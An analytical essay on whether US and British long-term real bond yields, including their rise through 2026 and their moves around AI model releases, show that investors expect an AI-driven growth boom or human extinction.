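Anyone who made this bet when the essay appeared has probably done well. A 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at maturity, bought in late 2022 at a yield of 1.6%, would have lost about a quarter of its real price by August 2026, when yields were close to 3%. AI may have had little to do with the rise in yields, but the rise shows that such a bet can pay off while money is still useful.

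Chow and colleagues concede that the bet never pays off in one case, where AI wipes out humanity overnight before investors notice the danger. Borrowing money to spend now avoids this problem, because the borrower benefits even if investors never notice. But borrowing by a few people, like extra spending by a few people, has little effect on rates.

The disagreement is therefore about how much warning there will be. Investors who expect a boom have good reason to sell bonds if they expect years of visible progress first, but no reason to if they expect the public to remain sceptical until the boom arrives. The more investors there are who expect visible progress, the more likely bond prices are to reflect their beliefs.

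### The cost of waiting

Investors may correctly expect a boom and still not bet on it. Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for the obstacles that stop traders from correcting a wrong price, and Halperin says in the Future of Life Institute interview that these obstacles are worse for trades that take a long time to pay off. For example, four years before a US presidential election, prediction markets can give surprisingly good odds to people with no real chance of winning, because anyone who bets against them has to tie up money for four years.

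A short seller of bonds has to pay the lender whatever the bonds pay, set aside money as security and give up other investments. The trade can also lose a lot if yields fall before they rise. Between October and December 2023, the US 30-year real yield fell by about half a point. A short seller of bonds with a duration of 20 years would have lost about 11%, and one who had borrowed to triple the bet would have lost about a third of the money put in. Brokers may force such a trader to close the position and miss any later rise in yields.

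Most professional traders also manage other people's money. Their clients tend to look at results every quarter or year, so a manager who bets that yields will jump in the 2030s could lose them long before then.

Investors who expect an AI boom do have some money. The Future of Life Institute interview describes a hedge fund started by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects interest rates to rise as bond traders catch on to AI. The fund reportedly had about $1.5 billion in 2025 and had returned 47%. But $1.5 billion is less than 0.01% of the $17 trillion Treasury market. An investor who can earn returns like the fund's also gives up a lot by waiting for bonds to fall.

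These obstacles matter much less to investors who already own long bonds. A manager who starts to worry about a boom can sell 30-year bonds and buy 5-year ones without borrowing. Limits to arbitrage could therefore keep yields low if the only investors expecting a boom were a small group who don't own long bonds, but probably not if a large share of long-bond holders expected one too.

### Buyers who need long bonds

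Some of those holders may have little choice. Suppose a pension fund has promised to pay someone $100, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years. If it buys an inflation-linked bond that pays that amount, it can keep the promise whatever happens to interest rates. If it buys short-term bonds instead and rates fall, it may not have enough to pay. Insurers that sell lifetime incomes face a similar problem, and regulators often encourage both to hold assets that match their promises.

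A pension fund that is legally required to make inflation-proof payments may want an inflation-linked bond even when its real yield is negative. This could explain why investors bought the 50-year British bond of 2021 at a real yield of −2.4%, although an ordinary saver could do better by storing non-perishable goods.

Captive buyers can lower yields, but they don't necessarily stop yields from responding to new beliefs. Suppose a government has issued $100 billion of long bonds and pension funds need $60 billion of them at any price. Other investors have to hold the remaining $40 billion, so the yield has to be high enough to satisfy them. If those investors start to expect a boom, they will demand a higher yield, and the price of all $100 billion will fall. Their beliefs stop affecting the yield only if the pension funds want nearly all the bonds and short selling is difficult.

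That might have been roughly true of 50-year British bonds. It is much harder to believe about US Treasury bonds, which have many kinds of buyers. The US 30-year real yield also rose by more than three percentage points between November 2021 and August 2026, so captive buyers clearly could not hold it down.

### Disbelief, inattention or hidden belief

Investors' reactions to news might help show whether they reject the boom, ignore it or believe in it, which the level of yields alone cannot show. Investors who have studied the case for a boom and rejected it should change their minds only when they see new evidence, while those who have never thought about it might react to a vivid argument that contains no new facts.

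Something like this may have happened in February 2026. An essay by Citrini, written as a memo from June 2028, described AI replacing office workers and consumer spending collapsing as a result. The essay spread very widely, and share prices fell at about the same time, though the fall may have had other causes. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin presents the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. It could equally suggest that many of them had not thought about the subject before, since the essay described an imagined future.

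Investors' written forecasts are also useful because, unlike bond prices, they aren't affected by pension rules or the cost of short selling. In the 2025 interview, Halperin said that the average ten-year growth forecast among investment banks and consultancies had barely changed, although a few individual forecasters were much more optimistic. If many people in finance expected a boom but bond prices didn't reflect it, the average forecast should have risen, so this is evidence against that explanation. It isn't decisive because, as Halperin points out, a price depends on the traders who are undecided between buying and selling, and they may know more than the average analyst.

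Halperin said in March 2026 that rates had not risen more because investors were not very confident that a transformation would come soon. Halperin thinks they may well be right about the next five or ten years, and perhaps even the next twenty. AI companies could make a great deal of money in a boom like that of the late 1990s while the economy grew far more slowly than 30% a year. A much larger acceleration could still come later. This explanation is mainly about disbelief, but Halperin had also said in 2025 that ideas about transformative AI were still spreading through Wall Street, so inattention may also be part of the reason.

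The most direct test would be to ask large investors how likely they think a boom is, whether they know the main arguments, and what they have done with their own bonds and spending. Low odds from investors who know the arguments would indicate disbelief, while inattention would be the explanation if most had never considered the question. For hidden belief to be the explanation, many wealthy investors would have to give high odds and still hold long bonds. Their reasons would show which of the theories above was right. Someone afraid of losing a job would fit Maresca's 2026 model, for example, while a fund manager following pension rules would be a captive buyer. Halperin had not seen a definitive survey even of how far these ideas had spread through the financial industry.

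## What long-term bond yields have implied since 2021

The US 30-year real yield rose from about −0.4% in late 2021 to about 3% in the summer of 2026. Around 70% of that rise came before 2024, well before AI companies began borrowing on a large scale.

| Date | US 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| November 2021 (monthly average) | −0.44% |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% |
| December 2023 (monthly average) | 1.95% |
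| 21 November 2024 | 2.31% |
| December 2025 (monthly average) | 2.58% |
| February 2026 (monthly average) | 2.52% |
| April 2026 (monthly average) | 2.66% |
| August 2026 (auction) | 2.97% |

The monthly averages come from FRED, and the November 2024 figure comes from its daily series. The figure for the end of 2022 comes from Chow and colleagues, and the auction result comes from TipsWatch.

In 2026, the nominal yield on 30-year Treasury bonds rose from a closing low of 4.632% on 27 February to a closing high of 5.664% on 5 October, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). By 25 November it had fallen to 5.234%.

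In the week of 17 August, the nominal 30-year yield was between 5.19% and 5.31% (FRED), 2.2 to 2.3 percentage points above the real yield at that month's auction. If that gap has stayed the same, the real yield peaked at roughly 3.4% in early October and was just under 3% in late November.

The 10-year real yield rose from 2.36% on 13 July (YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*) to 2.95% on 3 December (Lange's figure). If the 30-year yield was about 3% on both dates, the forward rate for years 10 to 30 fell from about 3.3% to about 3.0%. The increase would then be entirely in the first ten years, whereas a boom in the 2040s should mostly affect rates in later years. Even so, 3.0% is nearly double the forward rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022.

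Robertson (2026) reported for Reuters, in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, that British 10-year real yields were around their highest in more than a decade in August 2026. The price of the British 50-year bond sold in 2021 at a real yield of −2.4% is far more sensitive to changes in yields than that of a 10-year bond. If its real yield has risen only to zero, its buyers have already lost about 70% of their purchasing power, a loss they would otherwise have taken gradually over fifty years.

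### Splitting a yield into parts

The real yield on a 30-year TIPS is roughly the average real short-term rate that investors expect over those 30 years, plus the term premium and a liquidity premium because TIPS are harder to sell than ordinary Treasury bonds. An ordinary bond's yield also includes expected inflation and some compensation for the risk that inflation turns out higher than expected.

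If investors expect to be much richer in the 2040s, they should also expect high short-term rates then, so a belief in a boom should mainly raise the part of long-term yields that reflects expected short-term rates. A glut of long-term bonds should mainly raise the other part, the term premium.

Nobody can observe the parts separately, but surveys give a rough idea of their size. Professional forecasters in the Blue Chip survey expect the Federal Reserve's policy rate to settle at about 3.25%, or about 1.25% after subtracting 2% inflation, according to Haver Analytics' *The Real Rate Has Turned* (2026). If bond investors agree with the forecasters, more than half of a 3% real yield is a premium of some kind. If they don't, they may expect faster growth than the forecasters do.

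Economists also use term structure models to estimate the path of short-term rates that investors probably expect, and treat the rest of the yield as premiums. They estimate from past data how short-term rates tend to move, and assume that nobody can make a riskless profit by trading bonds of different maturities against one another. The results depend heavily on how quickly economists assume that rates return to normal, and a few decades of data aren't enough to determine that speed.

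Christensen and Rudebusch therefore use four of these models. Some remove only term premiums, while others also remove liquidity premiums. All four estimate the neutral rate, r*, as the average real short-term rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead.

Many estimates of r* have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. To find out why, Christensen and Rudebusch add up the changes in r* over the three days around each important piece of news about government budgets, AI or monetary policy. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI news, although much of the rise should have happened then if AI news had caused it. Budget news accounts for about 20% of the rise, probably an overestimate because the list of budget dates is generous. Nearly all of the fall in r* before 2020 happened in the days around Federal Reserve meetings, but none of the rise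 since then did. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

This is good evidence against the idea that each AI breakthrough pushed rates up. It is weaker evidence against a gradual rise in investors' expectations for AI, which would have moved yields mostly on other days. The data also end in 2025, before the sharp rise of 2026, and an r* for years five to ten would not reflect a boom that investors expected only in the 2040s.

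Haver Analytics reports that in the Federal Reserve Board's model of eleven advanced economies, the average neutral rate fell to about −0.3% after the 2008 financial crisis and has since risen to about 1.2%. In the model, most of the rise comes from the growing supply of government debt. A smaller part comes from a fall in the convenience premium, the extra price investors pay for government bonds because they are safe and easy to use as security for loans. Faster productivity growth also contributes in the United States, but less elsewhere.

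### Rival explanations of the 2026 rise

The nominal 30-year yield reached its low for the year on the last trading day before the US-Israeli war on Iran began. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* shows that TIPS yields jumped after the war started, as they had after the US tariff announcements of April 2025. But the monthly average 30-year real yield from FRED rose by only 0.14 percentage points between February and April, and rose more between April and August.

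Robertson reports that inflation expectations stayed broadly steady through the conflict and that real yields were pushing up nominal ones. A war would most naturally raise bond yields through inflation, since it can push up the price of oil. Axios' *What the rise in "real yields" says about markets* lists declining inflation worries among the reasons for higher real yields in the early summer. The real yield is the nominal yield minus expected inflation, so it rises if investors expect less inflation and nominal yields stay the same.

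Inflation can still raise real yields indirectly by making the Federal Reserve raise rates. PIMCO finds that expected policy rates account for most of the increase in the 10-year nominal yield since the war began, and thinks investors have overstated the effect of AI borrowing. Expected policy rates explain a rise in the 10-year yield better than a rise in the 30-year yield. If investors expect the real policy rate to be 1.5 percentage points higher for three years and then return to normal, the 10-year yield rises by about 0.45 points and the 30-year yield by only 0.15 points.

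#### Government deficits

The US budget deficit is about 6% of GDP, or $1.9 trillion a year, by Robertson's figures, and France and Britain have deficits of about 5% and 4%. In October the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of finance experts whether worsening public finances had contributed substantially to the rise in long-term yields across advanced economies. About 80% agreed, weighted by confidence, according to Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026). Many of them added that there were other causes too.

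Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, reaches the same conclusion from the national accounts, which record how much households, companies and governments each save or borrow. When companies invest more than the profits they retain, they draw on other people's savings. If AI companies were the main reason for higher yields, the corporate sector as a whole should be drawing heavily on those savings. Brooks finds that the sector's use of outside savings is far below the levels of the technology bubble of the early 2000s, whereas government borrowing is large by historical standards.

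That is a strong argument about who uses the most savings, but it doesn't quite show who caused the latest increase in yields. Bond prices should already reflect a large deficit that investors have long expected, so a smaller but unexpected rise in corporate borrowing could move yields more.

#### AI companies' borrowing

Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-August, Robertson reports, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) describes an attempt by AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, to measure the effect on Treasury yields. The study covers bonds issued by those three companies, Microsoft and Oracle. In the first three quarters of 2026, the five issued about $160 billion in dollar bonds with an average maturity of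 16.5 years. The US Treasury raised $800 billion over the same months through bonds of ten years or more, so the companies added about a fifth to the supply of long-term debt.

The economists at AMRO took the 14 days between January 2023 and October 2026 on which one of the companies announced a new bond, leaving out days with major economic news. They compared the change in yields on those days with the change on other days.

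| Part of the 10-year Treasury yield | Extra rise on announcement days |
|---|---|
| Nominal yield | 3.8 basis points |
| Real yield | 3.1 basis points |
| Term premium | 2.5 basis points |
| Expected inflation | not statistically significant |
| Expected short-term rates | not statistically significant |

The components overlap because part of the term premium is also part of the real yield. Most of the effect is in the term premium, where extra supply should appear. If all 14 rises in the real yield had lasted, they would add up to about 0.43 points, roughly a third of the increase in the 10-year real yield since the end of 2022.

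That total could be too low, since investors often expect large bond sales and may sell Treasuries before the announcement. It could also be too high, since some of the daily rises may have reversed, and companies prefer to sell bonds when investors are optimistic, which tends to be when Treasury yields are rising anyway. Fourteen days are too few to separate these effects with much confidence.

Bonds issued by AI companies may also compete less with Treasuries as the companies issue more of them. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that AI companies now pay a slightly larger premium over Treasury yields than they did before their borrowing accelerated in autumn 2025. An investor who wants a nearly riskless bond is therefore less likely to treat their bonds as equivalent to Treasuries.

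#### Expected growth from AI

The explanation closest to the 2023 argument is that investors now expect AI to make the economy grow faster. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank told Reuters that bond investors may have begun to anticipate slightly faster productivity growth from AI investment. That would still be far short of explosive growth. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, quotes Manoukian as saying that the AI explanation gets less attention than the others.

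#### Two AI scares

Falls in AI share prices offer a rough test of these explanations. If hopes for AI or borrowing by AI companies have pushed yields up, yields should fall on bad news about AI.

In mid-October 2026, bad news about CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, set off a fall in AI shares. On 15 October, the 10-year Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points and the 30-year yield by 10, although two inflation reports had come in higher than expected (Yardeni, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, 2026). It was the largest one-day fall in the 30-year yield in a year (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.427%*, 2026).

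AI shares fell again in early November, this time because investors feared tighter rules for data centres. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, treats that week as a natural experiment. Brooks finds that the sell-off had essentially no effect on long-term yields and takes this as support for the deficit explanation.

But one quiet week is weak evidence. Figures in Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026) show that the 30-year yield fell by about 5 basis points during the week of the sell-off, then rose by 22 the week after. Movements of that size could easily hide a modest effect of AI. Disappointing AI news could also raise Treasury yields in one way while lowering them in another. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that faster growth would raise tax revenue enough to make government debt considerably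 more valuable. If so, investors who lose faith in AI might demand a higher yield because they expect the government to collect less tax.

The October episode is also imperfect evidence, since investors often buy Treasuries when shares fall for any reason, but it suggests that the explanations overlap. Smith (2026) reports in *THINK Ahead* that two-year swap rates, which reflect the Federal Reserve's expected policy, rose 20 basis points after the inflation news and fell all the way back within hours when the CoreWeave news broke. Investors apparently thought the Fed would raise rates less if AI investment collapsed. Part of what PIMCO attributes to expected policy rates may therefore be an effect of AI.

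### ING's estimate

Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about 20% of the recent rise in long-term US yields to AI and consider inflation and government deficits the main factors, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Of the part due to AI, they attribute about 70% to expectations of faster productivity growth and 25% to borrowing by AI companies, which would be about 14% and 5% of the whole rise, respectively.

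The News International does not explain how these estimates were made or which months they cover, so they are best read as the judgement of experienced analysts rather than a measurement. They also differ sharply from AMRO's results, in which most of the effect of AI bond announcements is in the term premium. If that effect lasted, it would be several times larger than ING's 5%.

Even taken at face value, ING's shares imply a very small boom. The nominal 30-year yield rose by 1.03 percentage points between its February low and its October high. If that is the relevant rise, expected growth from AI accounts for about 0.14 points of it. If σ is 1, investors would expect growth to be 0.14 points faster each year, which would leave the economy about 4% larger after thirty years.

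ING also compares the present with the dot-com boom, when the 10-year real yield reached 4%. In early October 2026 it was about 2.9%, although ING thinks the case for faster productivity growth is arguably stronger now. Investors in 2000 hoped for something like a return to post-war growth, and hardly any expected 30% a year. A real yield of 3% therefore doesn't by itself show that investors expect faster growth now than they did then.

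### Demand for capital and expected wealth

AI could raise interest rates even if nobody expects to be rich in 2050. A company that expects a new data centre to pay for itself within six years and earn 10% a year will be willing to borrow at 6%. If many companies do the same, they have to offer higher rates to attract enough savings, and the government has to offer higher yields on its bonds too. Lenders only have to believe that a borrower such as Amazon will repay its debts, so they need no opinion about the distant future of AI.

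In the 2023 argument, rates rise for a different reason, which is that people are less willing to save because they expect to be much richer (or dead). The two mechanisms should have opposite effects on saving. When companies want to borrow more, the higher rate persuades households to save more. But if households save less because they expect to be rich, companies that can't afford the higher rate have to cut back.

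Under the Ramsey rule, a higher real rate implies that people plan for faster growth in their spending, but it doesn't show that they expect the economy to make them rich. With ρ of 1% and σ of 1, a household that faces a real rate of 4% instead of 3% will plan for its consumption to grow by 3% a year instead of 2%. It can achieve that by saving more now and spending the proceeds later.

Both rates and borrowing rose in 2026. Yasmin reports that US companies had issued $1.68 trillion of bonds by late August, nearly 27% more than in the same period of 2025. If households had simply become less willing to lend, companies would probably have borrowed less as rates rose. The rise in both suggests that growing demand for funds from companies and governments was the stronger force. Both mechanisms could still be at work, because expecting an AI boom gives companies good reason to build data centres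 and their shareholders good reason to spend.

A rise in yields caused by borrowing should also be shorter-lived than one caused by expectations of explosive growth. Robertson quotes Matt King of the research firm Satori Insights, who expects real yields to rise until they stop the borrowing that has been driving them up. A widespread expectation of explosive growth would persist after companies stopped building, and would keep forward rates high for the 2040s as well.

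### Implied odds of a boom or extinction

The simplifying assumption that a bond becomes worthless after explosive growth or extinction can also be used to convert a rise in yields into a probability that one of these events will happen. The results below are illustrative, because nobody knows how much of the rise is due to AI.

Suppose that the 30-year real yield has risen by 1.45 percentage points since the end of 2022, from 1.6% to 3.05%, and that AI caused all of it. Then

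P = 1 − e^(−30 × 0.0145) = 1 − 0.647

which is about 35%. Investors would see roughly a one-in-three chance that explosive growth or extinction begins within thirty years. The answer falls quickly if AI caused only part of the rise.

| Share of the rise due to AI | Rise due to AI | Implied chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.45 points | 35% |
| Half | 0.73 points | 20% |
| A fifth (ING's share for AI) | 0.29 points | 8% |
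| 14% (ING's share for expected growth) | 0.20 points | 6% |

For any given rise due to AI, the probability is a lower bound within the model, because the shortcut ignores the value a bond keeps if a boom comes late. The full model would give about 38% in the first row. The probability would also be higher if some investors want to own bonds because they fear that AI will make them poorer.

The calculation also assumes that investors saw no chance of a boom or extinction at the end of 2022. If they already saw a 10% chance, the first row becomes 42%, because the bond is now worth 64.7% of a price that already included a 10% discount.

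Even so, 35% is not a cautious estimate of what investors believe. It attributes to AI the effects that deficits, wars and rate increases have had on yields since 2022. It also assumes that investors see only two possibilities, ordinary growth or a transformation. With σ of 1, yields would rise by the same 1.45 points if investors were sure that growth would be 1.45 points faster for the next thirty years and saw no chance of explosive growth or extinction.

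### Whether investors are still sceptical

Chow and colleagues' 2023 description of investors still holds for explosive growth and extinction. Cotra's estimates imply a 63.5% chance of transformative AI within thirty years, nearly double the highest figure in the table. ING's shares would put investors' odds at less than a seventh of Cotra's.

It is no longer a good description of investors' attitude to AI in general. Strategists at large banks now list AI among the reasons for higher yields, and AI companies compete with governments for long-term loans. Some investors probably expect a modest rise in productivity growth, but bond yields aren't enough to confirm this, because the effect would be a few tenths of a percentage point and deficits alone could produce it.

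The rise also makes the low yields of 2021 and 2022 look like weaker evidence of scepticism than they did at the time. Max Kitson, a strategist at Barclays, told Reuters that central banks' bond purchases had suppressed yields but have now ended. If those purchases held yields down in 2021, they could also have hidden a small effect of AI. Officials may be holding yields down again. Brooks reports that in August 2026 the US Treasury bought back more of its long-term debt than investors expected, which many saw as an attempt to cap yields.

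Interventions of that size could mask investors' belief in a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043, which adds only half a percentage point to real rates in the model. They could hardly mask a confident belief that it will come soon, because a 50% chance within ten years would put the model's 30-year real rate at about 9.3%, nearly three times the estimated peak of October 2026.

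## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

Bond yields reflect deficits, wars and central bank policy as well as AI, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. An event study avoids part of this problem by measuring only how yields change around one kind of news. If investors learn something about the future of AI from the release of a new model, yields should move at about that time. Other news also moves yields, but if its timing is unrelated to the releases, its effects should roughly cancel out over many releases.

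According to the 2023 argument, a release that makes an AI boom or human extinction look closer should raise long-term yields. Andrews and Farboodi find that yields have tended to fall instead.

### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of their study covers 31 flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, starting with ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and ending with GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four laboratories because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The models have 30 release dates, since GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day in March 2023. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025.

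Andrews and Farboodi measure how yields change from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it, and again with 30 days on each side. They start before the release because information leaks. The evaluation group METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. A longer window captures more leaks and slow reactions, but also more unrelated news.

The windows overlap heavily. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on Wednesday 12 November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1 the following Monday, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro the day after that. That Monday was therefore the third trading day after one release, the day of another and the day before a third. A simple average over releases would count its change in yields three times. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to share it out:

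change in yield on a given day = sum of the effects of all releases whose windows include that day + other news

The regression estimates a typical effect for each day in the window around a release, and these daily effects add up to the total change. The method works properly only if every release has the same pattern of effects and the effects of neighbouring releases add together. Andrews and Farboodi consider it imperfect but better than ignoring the overlap.

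In simple averages, nominal Treasury yields fall by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and are still lower six weeks after the release. A fall of that size raises the price of a bond with a duration of 20 years by about 2%. The regression shows a similar fall, starting 10 to 15 trading days before the release. TIPS yields also fall, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the drop in nominal yields.

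### Could it be chance?

Yields often move by 10 basis points for no obvious reason. To see how often chance alone would produce a pattern like the one around AI model releases, Andrews and Farboodi draw 5,000 sets of random "placebo" dates and run the same regression on each set. Each set has the same number of dates in each year as the real releases. The p-value is roughly the share of random sets that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. Economists conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

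Another test, the time-shift test, keeps the release dates fixed and slides the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This preserves any clustering in the releases, which can happen when laboratories hurry to answer one another. But the test needs many months of data after each release, so it leaves out the last eight dates.

The p-values below include a correction for having looked at many maturities and at both ordinary bonds and TIPS.

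| Releases | Trading days on each side | p-value, random dates | p-value, time shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 "faster" | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 "slower" | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence from all 30 releases together is only suggestive. Just one of the four p-values is below 0.05, and a further correction for having tried two windows would double it to 0.078. The longer window was likely to give a weaker result because every trading day of 2025 lies within 30 trading days of at least one release, which leaves few ordinary days for comparison.

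### Faster and slower releases

Because a release can also disappoint, Andrews and Farboodi use Metaculus forecasts to judge whether each one was good or bad news about AI progress. The forecasters predict when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved closer to the present in the period around 17 of the releases ("faster") and further away around the other 13 ("slower").

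Yields fell significantly only around the faster releases. This doesn't prove that the two groups differ, since a result can be significant in one group and narrowly miss significance in the other. A better test ranks all 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then compares the two rankings. With the short window, the correlation for 10-year TIPS is 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the corrected p-value across all bonds is 0.003. With the long window, the correlation drops to 0.22 and the p-value rises to 0.441.

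Over about six weeks, news that general AI was closer was associated with lower long-term real yields, the opposite of the 2023 argument's prediction.

It is also odd that yields didn't rise around the slower releases, perhaps because these releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the average forecast probability rose by 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases and by 0.5 points around the slower ones. However, nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast has stayed above 95% since then.

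Andrews and Farboodi checked whether a few unusual dates produced the fall. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors were rushing into Treasury bonds. Leaving out any one date makes little difference. Leaving out two or three can make the fall statistically insignificant, but yields still fall around the faster releases. The fall also remains after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

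### What changed from the 2025 version

| | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates in the main analysis | 15, in 2023 and 2024 | 30, from November 2022 to December 2025 |
| Laboratories | Five, including DeepSeek | Four, without DeepSeek |
| Main measure | Median change in yields | Regression |
| Preferred window | 15 trading days on each side | 30 trading days on each side |

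Some release dates also changed. The date for Grok 1.5 moved from 28 March to 15 May 2024, which shows that dating a release takes some judgement.

In the 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi expected yields to move more than usual around releases, sometimes up and sometimes down. They found that the movements were of ordinary size but were downward unusually often. The ordinary size counts slightly against the idea that releases give investors a lot of news about AI, although a small, steady effect could easily be lost among larger movements with other causes.

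The Metaculus evidence was also weaker. The forecast arrival date for a less demanding kind of general AI moved earlier around the typical release, but the date for the more demanding kind, which the 2026 version uses to sort the releases, did not clearly change.

The blog Marginal Revolution answered the question in the title of Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 abstract with "No". In both versions of the paper, Andrews and Farboodi conclude nearly the opposite, that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI news seems to move the prices of bonds that are not directly connected with AI. The readings differ because a fall in yields might show that investors take AI seriously without showing that they expect it to make them rich.

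### Thirty releases in a simple model

Andrews and Farboodi use a model much like the Ramsey rule, with σ of 2, to estimate the change in beliefs implied by the fall in yields. They look at real forward rates for years 10 to 20, when any effect of AI on growth should be well under way. These rates fall by about 0.098 percentage points more around a release than around an average date.

If only expected growth changed, each release lowered it by 0.098 / 2, or 0.049 percentage points a year. If expected growth stayed the same, each release lowered the yearly chance investors assign to either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters by 0.098 percentage points. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields, but it would lower distant forward rates more than near ones, and Andrews and Farboodi find almost no such difference.

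These changes are small, but multiplied by 30 they would lower expected annual growth by 1.47 percentage points. Investors who expected consumption per person to grow by 1.8% a year in 2022 would now expect about 0.3%. Over thirty years, that would make people 10% richer instead of 71% richer. It is hard to believe that investors became that pessimistic during three years of rapid progress in AI.

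The other reading is no easier to accept. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, so it must have started at 2.93% or more. At that minimum, the chance over the twenty years from year 10 to year 30 would be about 45%. But the 30-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, lower than Chow and colleagues' model predicts for investors who see no chance of transformative AI.

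Around releases, long-dated ordinary Treasury bonds gained more than TIPS, though the difference is only marginally significant at some maturities. This is another reason to doubt that extreme outcomes fully explain the price moves. Both kinds of bond would be worthless to investors if humanity went extinct or wealth became unlimited, so a change in the chance of either outcome should move both prices by the same percentage.

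The totals are based on the assumption that investors' beliefs didn't move back between releases. Other AI news may have been encouraging enough to offset the releases. For that to be true, investors would have to be regularly disappointed by new models and encouraged by other AI news, even though forecasters on Metaculus were impressed by the models more often than not.

Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible and look for other explanations. Two of them are Maresca's, in which AI makes bond buyers poorer, and Caballero's, in which it enriches people who save a lot. Both depend on gains for the owners of AI capital, yet neither the S&P 500 index nor Nvidia's share price moved consistently around the releases.

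### Safer government debt

The economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents that yields fell because faster growth brings in more tax revenue and so makes US government debt safer.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which produces budget forecasts for Congress, estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government would collect $572 billion less revenue, while mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. The deficit would widen by $388 billion. This is less than the $529 billion difference between those two figures, probably because slower growth also lowers interest rates, which reduces the government's interest payments.

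When faster growth raises incomes, some people move into higher tax brackets, so tax revenue grows slightly faster than the economy. But the cost of Medicare depends mainly on how many people turn 65.

Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the $32 trillion market value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. The gain would be $2.5 trillion if faster growth didn't also raise interest rates. An extra 0.5 percentage points would add $6.5 trillion and keep the debt near 124% of GDP in 2055, instead of 172%.

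The post estimates that nominal yields would fall by about 70 basis points if bond prices fully reflected the extra 0.1 points, but elsewhere it puts the fall at 101 basis points. A 4% rise in price implies the first figure if the average duration of the debt is about six years and the second if it is four, so the conversion from prices to yields is rough.

Even so, under this explanation investors need to revise their growth forecasts much less than under the simple model. If a rise of 0.1 points in expected growth lowers yields by 70 basis points, a fall of 10 basis points requires a rise of only 0.014 points. Thirty such releases would have raised expected annual growth by about 0.4 points, a modest productivity boom.

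This effect stops once investors consider the debt perfectly safe, because more growth can't make it any safer. Under the Ramsey rule, however, each further point of growth keeps pushing yields up. Yields could therefore fall if investors expect a slightly better economy but rise steeply if they expect explosive growth.

Andrews and Farboodi doubt the explanation because the price of insurance against a US government default hardly changed around the releases. But this may be a poor test. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) describes research on days when investors learned that future deficits would be larger. Between 1997 and 2022, the 10-year yield rose by a total of about 4.3 percentage points on the days with the largest such news, yet the price of default insurance showed no systematic response. Investors seem to fear inflation and falling bond prices more than outright default. Lustig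 is defending a theory he helped propose, but this evidence comes from budget news unrelated to AI.

Corporate bonds are a bigger problem for the fiscal explanation. Their yields fell around the faster releases by about as much as Treasury yields did. If AI news had made only the government a safer borrower, corporate yields should have fallen less. The fiscal explanation could still be right if the same news also made companies safer, but it would then have to account for both changes.

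Whether bondholders gain also depends on Congress, because higher tax revenue benefits them only if the government keeps it. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years.

### Closed and open models

The main 2026 analysis includes only closed models, which developers keep private and sell access to. Companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral have instead released open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run.

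*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compares 24 closed releases with 23 open-weight ones, using windows of 15 trading days before and after each release.

| Change by 15 trading days after release | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year nominal yield | down 13 to 18 basis points | up 11 to 15 basis points |
| 30-year real yield | down 7 to 10 basis points | up 7 to 9 basis points |

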